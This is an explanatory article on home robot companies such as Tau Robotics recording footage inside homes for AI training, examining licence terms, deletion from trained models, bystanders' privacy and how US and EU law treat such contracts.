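# Data rights in home robot contracts: footage licences, unblurred faces and deletion from trained models

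## Why do companies want video from inside homes?

A home robot is a mobile machine with cameras that does chores in a private home, such as vacuuming, wiping counters or folding laundry. Households can buy one, rent one or book a visit by the hour. The robot needs its cameras to find its way around a room. Several makers also keep the footage and train AI models on it, hoping later robots will need less human help with the same chores. The footage may show a partner, a child or a nanny who never accepted any contract.

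Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, is unusually open about this exchange. It launched a cleaning service in late July 2026 at $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) describes a pilot open to 1,000 households, using humanoid robots that cost $50,000 each to make. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports a fleet of eight, most of them in use for development. A trained person off site controls the robot throughout each visit. Tau says of the video on its website, "It is the training data", and The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) quotes the company's statement that recording is "why the service is priced the way it is". The $30 has to cover the operator's hour, the staff who bring the robot and the wear on the machine, so Tau very probably accepts footage in place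 of part of the fee.

### What the robot records

Tau's robots film from the head and both wrists for the whole visit. The company says it has disabled the microphones. The robot also logs depth data, telemetry and every motion input from the operator. Depth data give the distance from the camera to each visible surface, which is enough to rebuild the rough shape of a room. Telemetry is the robot's log of its own joint positions, forces and balance state, according to *Tau Robotics*, a profile by Pebblebed, one of the company's investors.

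The operator's inputs are the least conspicuous part of the record but probably the most valuable for training. In teleoperation, a person elsewhere controls the robot and sees through its cameras. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, says in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid on its own, so a person does the work with some help from AI. Every second of that work pairs what the cameras showed with what a competent person did in response.

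### One chore, from the kitchen to the weights

When the robot wipes a dirty kitchen counter, the operator steers its hand and cloth from a station inside Tau's facility. If the robot saved ten moments a second (an illustrative figure), five minutes of wiping would yield 3,000 moments, each with its images, joint readings and command.

Tau stores the recording indefinitely unless the customer asks for it to be deleted. Supervisors and support staff can open it after a complaint or a safety problem. KTVU reports that the engineering team and the contractors who store and process data can also open it.

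The next step is labelling. Somebody has to cut the long recording into pieces and attach words to each one, such as "wipe the counter", because the finished model will have to follow instructions in words. Tau gives an outside labelling vendor view-only access. *Introducing Index*, from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, describes this stage more fully for video that people film of their own chores. Software screens each upload for quality. Human analysts then audit samples from individual contributors for attempts to cheat the filters, so people watch some of the video even though the process is largely automatic. Next, software discards segments that too closely resemble ones already in the collection, and the company adjusts the mix of tasks. The last step generates text captions.

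The last stage is training. The basic method for data of this kind is imitation learning: engineers fit a policy, meaning a function from what the robot senses to what it does next, so that it reproduces the operator's action. In the simplest version they look for the weights that minimise

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i,\ell_i)-a_i\right\rVert^2$$

Here *o* is what the robot recorded at moment *i*, *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* is the operator's action and *π* is the policy. The symbol *θ* stands for the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine what it does. If the operator moved the hand 2 cm to the left and the model's output is 5 cm, the error is 3 and the squared error 9. The training software then shifts the weights a very small amount in the direction that lowers the average error,

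$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where *η* sets the size of the step, and repeats this over a great many moments from many homes. Many current systems score how probable the model makes the operator's action instead of measuring a distance, and they predict a short run of movements at a time. The principle is the same.

After training, Tau can still delete the counter video file. It cannot delete the video's effect on the model's weights in the same way, because footage from all the other homes has changed the same weights. Tau says it will not use deleted footage again but cannot "un-train" a model.

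Companies want video from real homes in large part because of a well-known weakness in imitation learning. A robot trained to copy a human operator makes small mistakes, and each one can put it in a position the operator was never in. It has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task. Engineers can respond by recording more kinds of situation, or by having a person take over when the robot goes wrong and recording the correction. A company whose operators control robots live in people's homes can do both.

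### Predicting movements and predicting pictures

According to Pebblebed, Tau trains vision-language-action models on its footage and commands. Such a model turns camera images and a text instruction into robot movements; the policy in the formula above is a simple case. A world model has a different output. It predicts what will happen next, often by generating video. Given the present image and a proposed movement, it estimates

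$$p_\phi(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t)$$

which is the probability of each possible next image (*φ* stands for this model's own weights). Engineers can use a world model to test movements in prediction before the robot makes them, or to generate a short video of the chore and work back to the movements that would produce it. The humanoid maker 1X has built one for its household robot, NEO, and 1X says that it helps the robot cope with clutter and changing light. Pebblebed lists world models among Tau's lines of research as well.

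This difference matters to the people in the footage. A vision-language-action model is scored on movement during training, so a face in the frame is incidental input. A world model is trained to reproduce the picture itself, including any child who crosses the kitchen. Whether either kind of model memorises people, meaning that particular footage of them can be recovered from its weights, is a separate question that depends on many other factors.

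### Why the web is not enough

Developers of language models could train them on the huge amount of text on the web, but no similar source of data exists for robots doing housework. Figure's *Project Go-Big* says there is no "YouTube for robot behaviors", and Pebblebed describes existing robot datasets as often narrow, covering one environment, one set of objects or a small range of tasks.

YouTube has plenty of video of people cleaning, but it lacks the other half of each training pair: how hard the hand pressed, exactly where the fingers were, and what command would make a machine do the same. An engineer at the robotics start-up Sunday told Indie Hackers that training needs synchronised data on hand motion, force, the geometry of the scene and the identity of objects, and that nobody can scrape this from the public internet. The engineer built Sunday's data system and so has an interest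 in thinking this data necessary, but the point about missing forces and positions is hard to dispute.

Pooling data from different robots helps somewhat. Pebblebed cites a project in which 21 institutions combined data from 22 robots, and a large model trained on all of it improved the performance of several of the robots. It is less clear whether this carries over to a complete humanoid doing housework.

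Companies also want video from many different homes, as well as more hours of it. Bercan Kilic, a co-founder of the German data company MicroAGI, told The Free Press, "All we care about is diversity", and listed settings, lighting, objects and hand sizes. Figure reports that 1,000 hours of its Index collection cover 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, or about one environment for every nine hours of video. Figure's software discards segments that resemble earlier ones, so a tenth recording of the same sink may be worth nothing to the company.

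It is harder to say how much each additional home improves a robot. Figure says its internal results support the case for scale, and promises details. Robots are learning individual household skills quickly. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of tests of such skills and expected them to stand for years, but Scientific American reports that a San Francisco company's robot was meeting them within months. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at UC Berkeley, nevertheless told ABC News in July 2026 that he would be surprised if robots like Tau's could clean a house usefully. A robot that manages one task on camera may still fail in an unfamiliar flat, which is the problem that footage from many homes is supposed to fix.

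### How companies gather it

The most direct way for a company to get video from inside homes is to put a teleoperated robot there. 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and OODA Loop gives December 2026 as the planned delivery date. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a Wall Street Journal reporter's trial, and that for harder chores an employee in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot's body and sees through its cameras. Owners book these sessions for work that NEO cannot yet do, so each session both finishes the chore and produces a demonstration of it. Weave Robotics, another San Francisco company, makes a stationary laundry folder called Isaac. BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots* reports that seven of them are around the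 city to gather real-world data.

Filming people appeals to companies because it produces far more video than running robots does. Tau's seven or eight robots would record up to 64 hours of footage in an eight-hour day, while Figure's Index app receives 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. However, video of people doesn't include the commands and forces that a robot can record.

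In September 2025 Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, an asset manager that has more than 100,000 residential units and also invested in Figure. Figure said collection had begun but not how many of those homes it would film. After training only on first-person video of people moving about in Brookfield homes, its robots could walk through cluttered rooms on commands such as "go to the fridge". This weakens the argument that robots can learn only from robot data, though walking to a fridge involves much less contact and force than scrubbing one. By about August 2026 Figure had moved on to Index, through which anyone can film their own chores for pay or book a helper who films while working. It reports 16 million videos and $15 million in payments over four months.

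Shift, an offshoot of MicroAGI, sends out cleaners with cameras on their caps. It opened in New York in late May 2026, offering free cleaning to anyone who allows recording, and Semafor's *AI startup offers free home cleaning to train robots* (2026) reports demand for "thousands and thousands of bookings". MicroAGI anonymises the video, sells it to AI labs and keeps some for its own research. The cleaner who came to a Free Press reporter's flat in Brooklyn promised that the software would blur any face. The free cleaning may partly be a way to recruit people to film themselves at home. Cleanfax's *AI Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning for Data* says this work pays $20 an hour plus bonuses, and cites a claim on Shift's website that more than 10,000 "operators" together earned over $5 million in one quarter.

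In May 2026 Pronto, a Bengaluru company that sends domestic workers at short notice, confirmed that it had recorded household tasks for AI training, after the news site Entrackr reported on an investor's memo. According to *Pronto admits to recording household tasks for AI training after backlash* (Rai, 2026), the memo described pilots with "leading physical AI labs" and moving quickly to commercialise the data. Pronto replied that the pilot reached 0.1 per cent of customers, who opted in before each booking and paid extra for the camera. The company handles about 25,000 orders a day, so if those customers book as often as the rest, the pilot covered about 25 visits a day. Two competitors, Snabbit and Urban Company, said they had never done anything similar.

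Sunday collects training data from homes without sending in a robot or a camera-wearing visitor. Its Skill Capture Glove records the wearer's movements during ordinary chores. When the company introduced its robot, Memo, in November 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported a training set of about 10 million episodes from more than 500 homes, an average of up to 20,000 per home. The Sunday engineer gives the total size as just over 200 terabytes, or about 20 megabytes per episode. An episode is therefore probably a brief movement, such as lifting a plate, rather than a whole chore. The engineer puts the number of gloves at more than 2,000, while Asplund, in the investment research note *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, puts it at more than 1,000.

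### Who may be in the picture

The customer who books a robot has at least had the chance to read the terms. A bystander is anyone else the cameras record. *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes*, a research review by Saqib, He and colleagues, sorts bystanders by their relationship to the device's owner. Live-in bystanders are family members and tenants. Visiting bystanders are guests and friends, and later work using the same classes also includes domestic workers. Uninvolved bystanders are neighbours and passers-by.

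People who live in the home are likely to have the most exposure, especially if the robot comes every week, as one of Tau's does in two San Francisco neighbourhoods. They can also talk to the customer beforehand and leave the room. A nanny at work when the robot arrives has less choice, because the nanny's employer booked it. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which people who did not know the owner well, or had no control over the space, were the most uneasy about recording, while family and close friends worried less. A neighbour who knocks during a visit may never learn that a robot was filming.

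Footage can also reveal details about people who are not in the room, through a prescription on the counter or a name on an envelope. Pronto's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) require customers to take reasonable steps to cover or remove identity documents, letters and screens before recording starts, and to tell family members, staff and visitors about the camera where practicable. Unlike these people, the worker who wears the camera works under an arrangement with the company, and the worker's hands are the subject of the video.

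Makers of ordinary smart-home products have given bystanders little thought. In a study of 49 Chinese smart-home apps, 36 of which could operate cameras, He and colleagues examined privacy policies and interfaces. They found no explicit recognition of bystanders as people with their own data rights, and no privacy controls for them, in any category of device.

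## What do home robot contracts let the company do with the footage?

Tau's customers cannot book a clean without agreeing to the recording. Most of what the public knows about that agreement comes from The Gadgeteer, which went through the terms and privacy policy at the end of July 2026, and KTVU, which quoted Tau's website at length in August. The service has changed since then, so Tau may have changed some of the wording. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a test by an MIT Technology Review reporter, gives new prices of $60 for a weekly clean with two robots and $100 for a single visit. By November, Tau had done only a couple of hundred cleanings. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports visits of one to three hours and a waitlist that now includes Los Angeles.

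### Recording as a condition of the clean

During a Tau visit, an operator uses live video to steer the robot. Tau also saves the video, which lets staff look into complaints, and trains models on it. Cleaning a kitchen requires only the live video, but customers cannot agree to that alone. KTVU reports that recording is not optional. According to Tau's website, there is "no separate, sanitized copy" for training.

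The practical case for sending video out of the house may weaken. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help, and Koch told CBS News that he expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. A visit without an operator would not need a live feed. Customers find the operator's need for video the easiest reason to accept, but Tau would still want recordings to find out why a robot had failed and to train the next model. The recording clause will therefore probably remain after operators are gone.

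Each robot films from three positions, so two robots on a one-hour visit record about six hours of video. A household that books weekly supplies more than 300 hours a year.

Tau's website lists two purposes for the footage, running the cleaning and training models that the company hopes will eventually do the job without an operator. It is less clear whether "the job" means only cleaning. Weinzierl said Tau is considering other physically demanding work for its robots someday, including mould remediation and home health care. Video of a customer washing up might well help train a home-care robot. Whether Tau could use it that way depends on whether the licence itself limits how the footage can be used, because a purpose stated in a privacy policy does not automatically narrow a licence in the terms of service.

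Tau's current prices only loosely fit its claim that the recording explains them. Footage from a new home should be worth more to Tau than footage from a tenth visit to the same home, yet one-off customers pay $40 more than repeat customers. Transport and scheduling probably affect the price more than the value of any single home's video does. Shift charges nothing for a visit by its camera-wearing cleaners. A Free Press reporter heard that it pays them about $30 an hour, so Shift or its investors must think an hour of this video is worth at least that much.

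### What each licence word permits

A licence is permission to do something that the person granting it could otherwise object to. Tau's is slightly odd because customers usually license things they have made, such as photographs they upload, whereas Tau's own robot and operator make the recording. The customer's licence therefore probably matters more as evidence that they agreed to the use of pictures of their home than as a copyright permission. Ownership of the recording is less clear when the household has bought the robot.

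The Gadgeteer reports that Tau's licence is perpetual, worldwide and royalty-free, and that it continues after the account is closed. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, drawing on The Register, also describes it as perpetual and worldwide.

**Perpetual** means the permission has no end date. A customer who has three cleans in 2026 and closes the account in 2027 has still given Tau permission to train a model on the footage in 2035. By contrast, YouTube's standard licence ends when the uploader removes the video. The survival clause in Tau's terms rules out any argument that the permission was meant to end when the customer left.

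**Irrevocable** means that the person who gave the permission cannot withdraw it. It differs from perpetual, because a licence can have no end date and still allow cancellation. That difference decided *Nano-Proprietary v. Canon* (2008), a US appeal about a patent licence that was both perpetual and irrevocable. The court held that even if Canon had broken the agreement, Nano-Proprietary could not terminate the licence, because the parties had agreed that it was irrevocable. Neither KTVU nor The Gadgeteer reports the word "irrevocable" in Tau's terms. Tau also promises to stop using footage after a deletion request, which in effect allows a limited withdrawal of permission.

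**Worldwide** means the licence has no geographic limit. Tau could film a flat in San Francisco and train on the video in a data centre abroad, or use the resulting model in another country. This matters because Tau plans to expand internationally by 2028, Koch told CBS News.

**Royalty-free** means that Tau owes the customer nothing further, however much money a model trained on the footage earns. The customer's only compensation is any discount included in the original price. Other companies pay for similar material. Figure's reported payments for its Index app go directly to the person filming and average a little under $1 per video.

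A **sublicensable** licence would let Tau give another company permission to use the footage for that company's own purposes, such as training a competing robot. A contractor that only stores or labels video on Tau's behalf does not necessarily need such permission. The footage would have many potential buyers. PYMNTS cites an estimate by Ali Ansari, chief executive of the data company Micro1, that robotics companies spend over $100 million a year on real-world training data from specialist collectors. Neither main account of Tau's terms mentions a right to sublicense, and Tau says that it does not sell or share customers' data. That promise is useful, but companies commonly keep the right to revise their privacy policies, so it gives less lasting protection than a licence that excluded sublicensing.

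**Transferable** would let Tau hand the licence to another company, for example by selling its footage collection. A buyer of the whole business would often control the licence even without this word, because the same company still holds it and only the shareholders change. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by its main manufacturer, Picea. A start-up with eight robots could easily be sold too, which would put the footage under the control of people the customer hadn't dealt with.

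Reddit's user agreement has for years combined all six words in its licence over what people post. The wording of the licence that The Gadgeteer describes looks fairly ordinary by comparison, but the material it covers is unusual. Reddit users choose each post, while Tau's customers license an hour of whatever happens in front of the cameras. Whether such a licence binds the customer, let alone a guest, is a separate question.

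### Storage, deletion and the point of no return

Tau's perpetual licence is of little use once no copy of the video remains, so in practice it depends on Tau's rule of keeping video until the customer asks for its deletion. A customer who closes their account without requesting deletion leaves both the recording and the licence in place.

A deletion request has a deadline, and the two accounts differ slightly on when it falls. The Gadgeteer reports that Tau cannot un-train a model that the footage has already shaped, which suggests that a request works fully until training takes place. KTVU reports that Tau cannot remove individual visits once the footage is in a model's training pipeline. A request made after the footage enters the pipeline but before training starts would therefore be in time on The Gadgeteer's account and too late on KTVU's. Neither outlet reports how soon after a visit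 the video enters the pipeline, so a customer who wants the footage deleted should ask on the day of the visit.

Tau's promise not to reuse deleted footage covers the file, but the footage's effect on a model's weights can pass to later models, because engineers often build a new model by continuing to train an old one. A model that Tau releases years later could carry some influence from the deleted footage even if nobody had opened the video again.

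It is also unclear how much data a deletion request removes. KTVU describes the deletion of video footage, but the robot also logs depth data, telemetry and the operator's commands, and neither account covers what happens to those. Depth data are more sensitive than joint positions, which reveal very little about a family.

Tau also uses the video to write a service record of what the robot cleaned, how long it took and anything that went wrong. It keeps these records for seven years, a common period for business documents that a company may need in a tax audit or a dispute. The record probably survives a deletion request, because Tau will want it if a customer claims in 2028 that a robot broke a vase, whether or not the video still exists. The reported terms set no other fixed period, so the video, which reveals far more, has no time limit.

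### Who can watch, and where the robot can go

The live picture goes only to an operator station inside Tau's facility. The operator can talk to people in the home through a speaker but cannot hear them. Saved video is less restricted, and authorised people can open it remotely, according to The Gadgeteer. When CBS News asked about security, Koch replied that Tau has "full control" over the data and that the cameras, networking and computers are all its own. But Tau also relies on outside contractors, so its control of the hardware does not mean that only its employees handle the video.

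The labelling vendor has view-only access, which should prevent its workers from downloading files through the system but can't stop them from photographing a screen. Images from home robots have leaked at this stage before. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review published an investigation into pictures that test versions of iRobot's Roomba had taken inside homes, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot had sent images to Scale AI, a labelling company, and gig workers in Venezuela had posted some of them in online groups. iRobot said these were development robots whose users had agreed in writing to the recording. The case isn't evidence about Tau's vendor, but it shows why the number of people with access matters even when each has a legitimate reason to look.

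Tau keeps its robots out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in during booking, and customers can mark any other room, area or object as off-limits. Tau passes these instructions to the operator, so the limits depend on a person following them. They restrict where the robot goes but not what its cameras record, so a robot vacuuming the hall will film whatever is visible through an open bedroom door. The bathroom rule may protect fewer people than it appears to, because bathrooms are among the rooms people most want somebody else to clean. Tau advertises one of its robots, Chelsea, for kitchens and bathrooms, and a customer who wants it to clean the bathroom must allow filming there.

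Tau also promises not to run facial recognition, build face templates or match faces across visits. A face template is a set of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face to find the same person in other pictures. Without templates, Tau's systems cannot automatically link a babysitter in one home to the same babysitter in another. The faces remain recognisable to anyone who watches the footage, and a future owner of the footage could compute templates from it if it abandoned the promise. If Tau keeps the promise, it also has no quick way to find every clip of a guest who asks for deletion. The guest would have to supply the address and the date, and might not know that there had been more than one visit.

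### What other makers allow

Some home robots work without routinely sending video to their makers. Matic's camera-guided robot vacuum does all its processing on the machine. Under its *Privacy Policy*, Matic collects no video or audio except in limited support cases that the owner explicitly authorises. Amazon says its household robot, Astro, keeps navigation sensor data on the device and sends video to the cloud only when the owner uses a feature that needs it, such as live view or a video call. An owner with a suitable subscription to Ring, Amazon's home-security business, can also have Astro patrol the house and stream what it finds to Ring's cloud storage.

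Roborock, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums, promises that it trains its voice model only on data from its own laboratories. The promise does not cover the model that a vacuum needs to recognise obstacles in camera images. Video calls through the robot are off by default, and an owner has to enable them in the app and then press a physical button on the machine, which stops anyone from switching them on remotely.

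Ecovacs, which makes the Deebot vacuums, has claimed much broader rights. *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, by the security specialist Schneier, drew attention in October 2024 to an Australian news report about the company. Ecovacs's privacy policy at the time allowed it to collect maps of the home, voice recordings, photos and video for research, and to keep and use recordings after the owner had deleted them in the app. This was harsher than Tau's terms, in which Tau at least undertakes to stop using the video. Ecovacs said that owners took part voluntarily through a product improvement programme, but the Australian Broadcasting Corporation found that the app did not tell them what data they would be handing over.

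It is harder to tell whether owners of NEO, 1X's robot, can refuse to let the company train on their footage, because reports conflict. Fortune (2025) reported that for complex chores, owners must let a 1X employee see through the robot's cameras, which also helps to train it. TechSpot's *The first consumer humanoid robot is here* relays 1X's statement that owners fully control when an operator can take over and what the operator may do. Rings on the robot's head change colour while someone is in control.

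These reports are compatible if an owner can refuse a remote session but can't have one without supplying training data. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that the company couldn't improve the product without owners' data, which is consistent with that reading. None of this settles what 1X does with video recorded while NEO works by itself. All of these statements date from around the opening of orders, before 1X had delivered NEO to customers, so the contract that owners accept with the robot could be stricter or more generous. An interviewee in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* warned that data an owner believes to be private may be exposed through a subpoena, a search warrant or hacking.

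| Product | When video or images leave the home | What the company does with them | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau cleaning visit | Throughout the visit | Trains on all of it, with faces unblurred | Excluded rooms, stopping the visit, later deletion of video |
| 1X NEO | When a remote operator takes over; unclear at other times | Trains on operator sessions; reports conflict on refusal | When an operator may take over and what the operator may do |
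| Ecovacs Deebot (2024 policy) | Under a product improvement programme | Research, including AI training | Joining the programme; deletion in the app did not bind Ecovacs |
| Roborock vacuums | During video calls | Carries the call; the voice model uses only laboratory data | Video calls stay off until the owner enables them on the robot |
| Matic vacuum | During support that the owner authorises | Provides support | Whether to authorise it |
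| Amazon Astro | During live view, calls, recording or patrols | Provides the feature, including cloud storage | Which features to use |

The differences in the table seem to depend a good deal on the type of robot. A vacuum that navigates on its own doesn't need to show anyone the room, so its maker can easily offer privacy. Tau and 1X rely on remote operators for tasks their robots cannot yet do, and those operators need to see the home. But using remote control doesn't require a company to train on all the footage. Tau could, for instance, offer a higher-priced visit and delete the footage after a week.

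Tau is fairly typical in using customers' recordings to improve its product and in setting no end date for storage. It is less typical in making training a condition of the service and in stating plainly that its models learn from unblurred faces. Shift, which also exists to gather training video, tells people that its software will blur them. Tau also admits that it cannot un-train a model. Few companies disclose this, though every company that trains on household footage has the same difficulty, so a customer comparing policies could easily mistake a competitor's silence for better protection.

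### Who answers for the guests

A company that films in private homes usually has a contract with only one of the people there. It can try to deal with the others by putting duties on the customer, and the wording of those duties matters a great deal.

The mildest kind is a notice duty, under which the customer agrees to tell other people about the camera. Pronto's terms in India require this only as far as is practicable, so a customer who put a sign on the door and told the nanny about the recording would probably have done enough, even if a neighbour walked in unannounced.

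Under a consent warranty, the customer makes the much more demanding promise that everyone on camera has agreed. If a guest at a dinner party never agreed, the customer has broken the contract without doing anything deliberately wrong. The warranty also gives the company something to show a regulator or a court, but it doesn't create the guest's consent, because a customer can't agree on behalf of another adult simply by ticking a box.

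With an indemnity, the customer also agrees to cover the company's losses if someone else makes a claim. Suppose a visitor sues the robot company over a recording and the company spends $20,000 on lawyers. Under a broad indemnity, the company could ask the host to pay, even though the company chose to record continuously and keep the video. Many home camera makers use a milder version. Ring's terms, for example, have long made owners responsible for complying with privacy and recording laws.

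Neither KTVU nor The Gadgeteer reports a clause in which Tau's customers vouch for their guests. Tau does require an adult to stay in the home for the whole visit, and rules out key handoffs, lockboxes and door codes, so someone is there to warn other people and answer the door. The Gadgeteer reports that anyone present can stop the visit at any point. This lets even a guest or a cleaner's child object, which most smart-home products don't allow to the same extent.

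If someone stops the visit, the customer loses the fee unless Tau chooses to refund it. Tau did waive the charge for the MIT Technology Review reporter, but that reporter's first visit ended early because the company's own robot struggled on the stairs and repeatedly stalled. A nanny who would rather not appear in the training data has to stop a service that an employer has paid for, probably in front of the employer. Stopping the robot also doesn't delete the footage it has already recorded. Someone still has to ask Tau to do that, and KTVU describes this as a request the client makes.

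## Is a perpetual licence binding, and on whom?

A California court would probably hold an adult customer to Tau's licence. The licence does very little to bind anyone else in the footage, because contracts like this treat two permissions that work differently as if they were one.

A licence over the recording treats the video as property and determines who may copy it, keep it or pass it on. Privacy law governs permission to use information about a person, and normally only that person, or a parent in the case of a young child, can give it. A wedding photographer can own every picture and still need a guest's agreement before using the guest's face in an advertisement.

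A property licence lasts as long as the parties agreed, but under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people who have consented to the use of their data can withdraw that consent before the licence ends. A robot company in Europe could therefore hold a valid perpetual licence over a video that it may no longer lawfully use.

### Who owns a robot's video?

In US law, copyright belongs at first to the author, the person whose creative choices produced the work. The threshold for creativity is low, and courts have almost always protected photographs, finding enough creativity in the angle, the lens or the moment of the shot. Nobody makes such choices when an unattended camera records. LoMonte and Reed (2025), in *Does the Name “Naruto” Ring a Bell?*, conclude that raw doorbell-camera video probably has no copyright unless somebody adds creative elements to it. They found no litigation on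 the question. Their title refers to a macaque that took a selfie with a photographer's camera, after which the US Copyright Office made clear that an animal's photograph does not qualify for copyright.

Some lawyers disagree. According to *Placing Camera Could Support Copyright Ownership*, an article in the law firm newsletter IP Tech Knowledgy, whoever positions a camera should usually count as the author, even if absent when it records, because choosing the angle and considering the light involve artistic judgement.

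A Tau visit doesn't fit either account neatly. The operator moves the robot's cameras all the time, but in order to see the sink, and has no interest in composing a picture. A court might find the small amount of creativity it needs in those movements or might decide that they serve only the cleaning. If a copyright exists, it very probably belongs to Tau, since US law treats an employer as the author of what its employees make on the job. (Tau would need a signed transfer from an operator who was an independent contractor.)

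The customer has a weak claim either way, because appearing in a picture does not make someone its author. In *Shah v. NYP Holdings*, described in a case note on Mondaq, a federal court in Illinois held that a plaintiff photographed by a bystander was not the author of the photographs. The court also rejected joint authorship because there was no evidence that both people had intended it.

Robot owners have a slightly better argument. IP Tech Knowledgy's *Ownership of Videos Taken with Remote Cameras* points out that a remote recording can have more than one author. Someone who sends a NEO to a particular corner of the kitchen might claim a share of the authorship alongside the 1X employee steering it. When NEO works by itself, the video is most like doorbell footage and may have no author.

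So a Tau customer has little copyright to license, except in things they made themselves that appear in the footage. A painting they bought doesn't count, because its copyright normally stays with the painter. People who film their own chores for Figure's Index app make the video themselves, so they may eventually be able to end even a perpetual copyright licence. US copyright law lets authors end a licence 35 years after granting it, whatever the contract provides, unless the work was made for hire.

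If nobody owns the copyright, Tau can train on the video simply because it has the file. A customer whose kitchen appears in a leaked clip also could not use a copyright complaint to get a website to remove the clip, and would have to rely on privacy law.

### People who never accepted the terms

A contract generally binds only the people who made it. American courts have tested this rule in disputes over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, mostly on whether a household member has to take a complaint to private arbitration instead of court.

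In *B.F. v. Amazon*, children claimed that Amazon had improperly stored or used their voiceprints. Their parents had accepted terms with an arbitration clause, but the Ninth Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold the children to it because their claims relied on state statutes and not on their parents' contracts. Nobody disputed that the parents themselves would have had to arbitrate, according to *Amazon Can’t Force Arbitration of Minors’ Privacy Lawsuit Over Alexa Recordings* (2021) on Eric Goldman's blog.

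Other rulings have favoured the companies under equitable estoppel, a doctrine that stops people who take the benefit of a contract from escaping its burdens. *Ninth Circuit Sends Alexa Surreptitious Recording Case to Arbitration*, on Eric Goldman's blog, covers *Tice v. Amazon*, in which a woman who had not signed up for Alexa sued over recordings in her home. The trial judge sent her to arbitration over recordings made while she or somebody else was using the device, but not over recordings that nobody in the household had prompted. The Ninth Circuit then sent the case to arbitration. *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* describes a similar result against children whose parents had accepted the terms of Roku, a maker of streaming devices. The families brought 14 claims, several about the children's personal information.

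These cases decide who hears a dispute, not whether the recording was lawful, and a child sent to arbitration keeps the claim. For home robots, they suggest that a person's position depends partly on how much they use the service. A partner who lives in the flat and instructs the robot looks much like Tice. A neighbour who comes to the door has not benefited from Tau's contract and would not rely on that contract in a claim under a privacy statute.

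Careful drafting doesn't make a licence binding on people who haven't agreed to it. Bear Robotics, which supplies robots to businesses, defines "Usage Data" in its *Customer Agreement Terms & Conditions* to include images and recordings of patrons. That may settle whether Bear or the restaurant controls the recordings, but the diner hasn't agreed to the contract.

A warranty that everyone on camera has consented has the same weakness. Suppose a host gives that warranty and a friend arrives halfway through the clean. In a service like Tau's, the operator sees the friend on the live feed, so the company could hardly claim to have relied on the host's word. The operator could tell the friend about the recording through the speaker but, with the microphones off, could not hear the friend refuse. Arlo, which makes home security cameras, asks for less. It tells customers to use its person-recognition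 feature only as local law allows, and warns that the law may require them to get consent from the people the cameras identify.

An indemnity could make the host pay for the friend's claim, but California limits such clauses. Under its Civil Code, a contract is unenforceable if its object is to exempt someone from responsibility for their own violation of law, and a promise to cover a future act is void if the protected party knows the act is unlawful when doing it. A company that knew it needed the friend's consent and filmed anyway could not safely rely on the indemnity. The host would be more exposed if the company had made an honest mistake. A product liability and privacy litigator writing on Mondaq thinks a homeowner's policy likely doesn't cover liability for a robot's unauthorised collection of a visitor's data.

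### Would a court hold the customer to it?

In California the company must first show that the customer agreed. The Ninth Circuit set out the usual test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). A website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, and the user must clearly signal agreement, for example by clicking a button next to that notice. The company in that case lost because its notice was in tiny grey type. Tau is in a stronger position because its website bluntly describes the recording and the unblurred faces, so a customer who clicked to accept would struggle to claim surprise.

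A customer could still argue that the licence is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. California courts look for unfairness in both how the contract was made and its terms, and a lot of one can make up for less of the other. Tau's contract is take-it-or-leave-it, which helps the customer. But customers in San Francisco can easily hire human cleaners who don't film, so the customer would have to show that the licence itself is harsh. The best evidence would be that it never ends and that the customer can't get the cleaning without it.

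Tau has a respectable defence. It says openly what it takes, and at launch it charged very little in return. The Gadgeteer reports that a competitor, Gatsby, charged $150 for a humanoid clean in San Francisco in May 2026, five times Tau's opening price. Tau also says that working in real homes is the only way it knows to develop a robot that works alone. PYMNTS gives a technical reason: simulators still model the physics of grasping real objects poorly. Adults trade privacy for money in other settings, and a court that refused to let them do so here might end the cheap service.

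I would be inclined to accept most of this argument for the adult who books.

It does less to justify a permanent licence. Tau can't take footage out of a trained model, so it needs lasting permission for models that already exist. That doesn't require keeping the raw video for ever, although Tau could reply that it needs the old recordings again whenever it trains a new model from scratch. A Californian judge who found the clause unconscionable could limit it under the Civil Code instead of striking it out.

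European law is stricter with this sort of clause. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13/EEC), a term that the consumer did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that national judges may not rewrite it into a milder one. The directive also lists terms that may be unfair, and several match features of data licences. These terms bind consumers irrevocably to conditions they had no real chance to read beforehand, let the company change the contract without a valid reason stated in it, or let it transfer its rights in a way that may reduce the consumer's guarantees.

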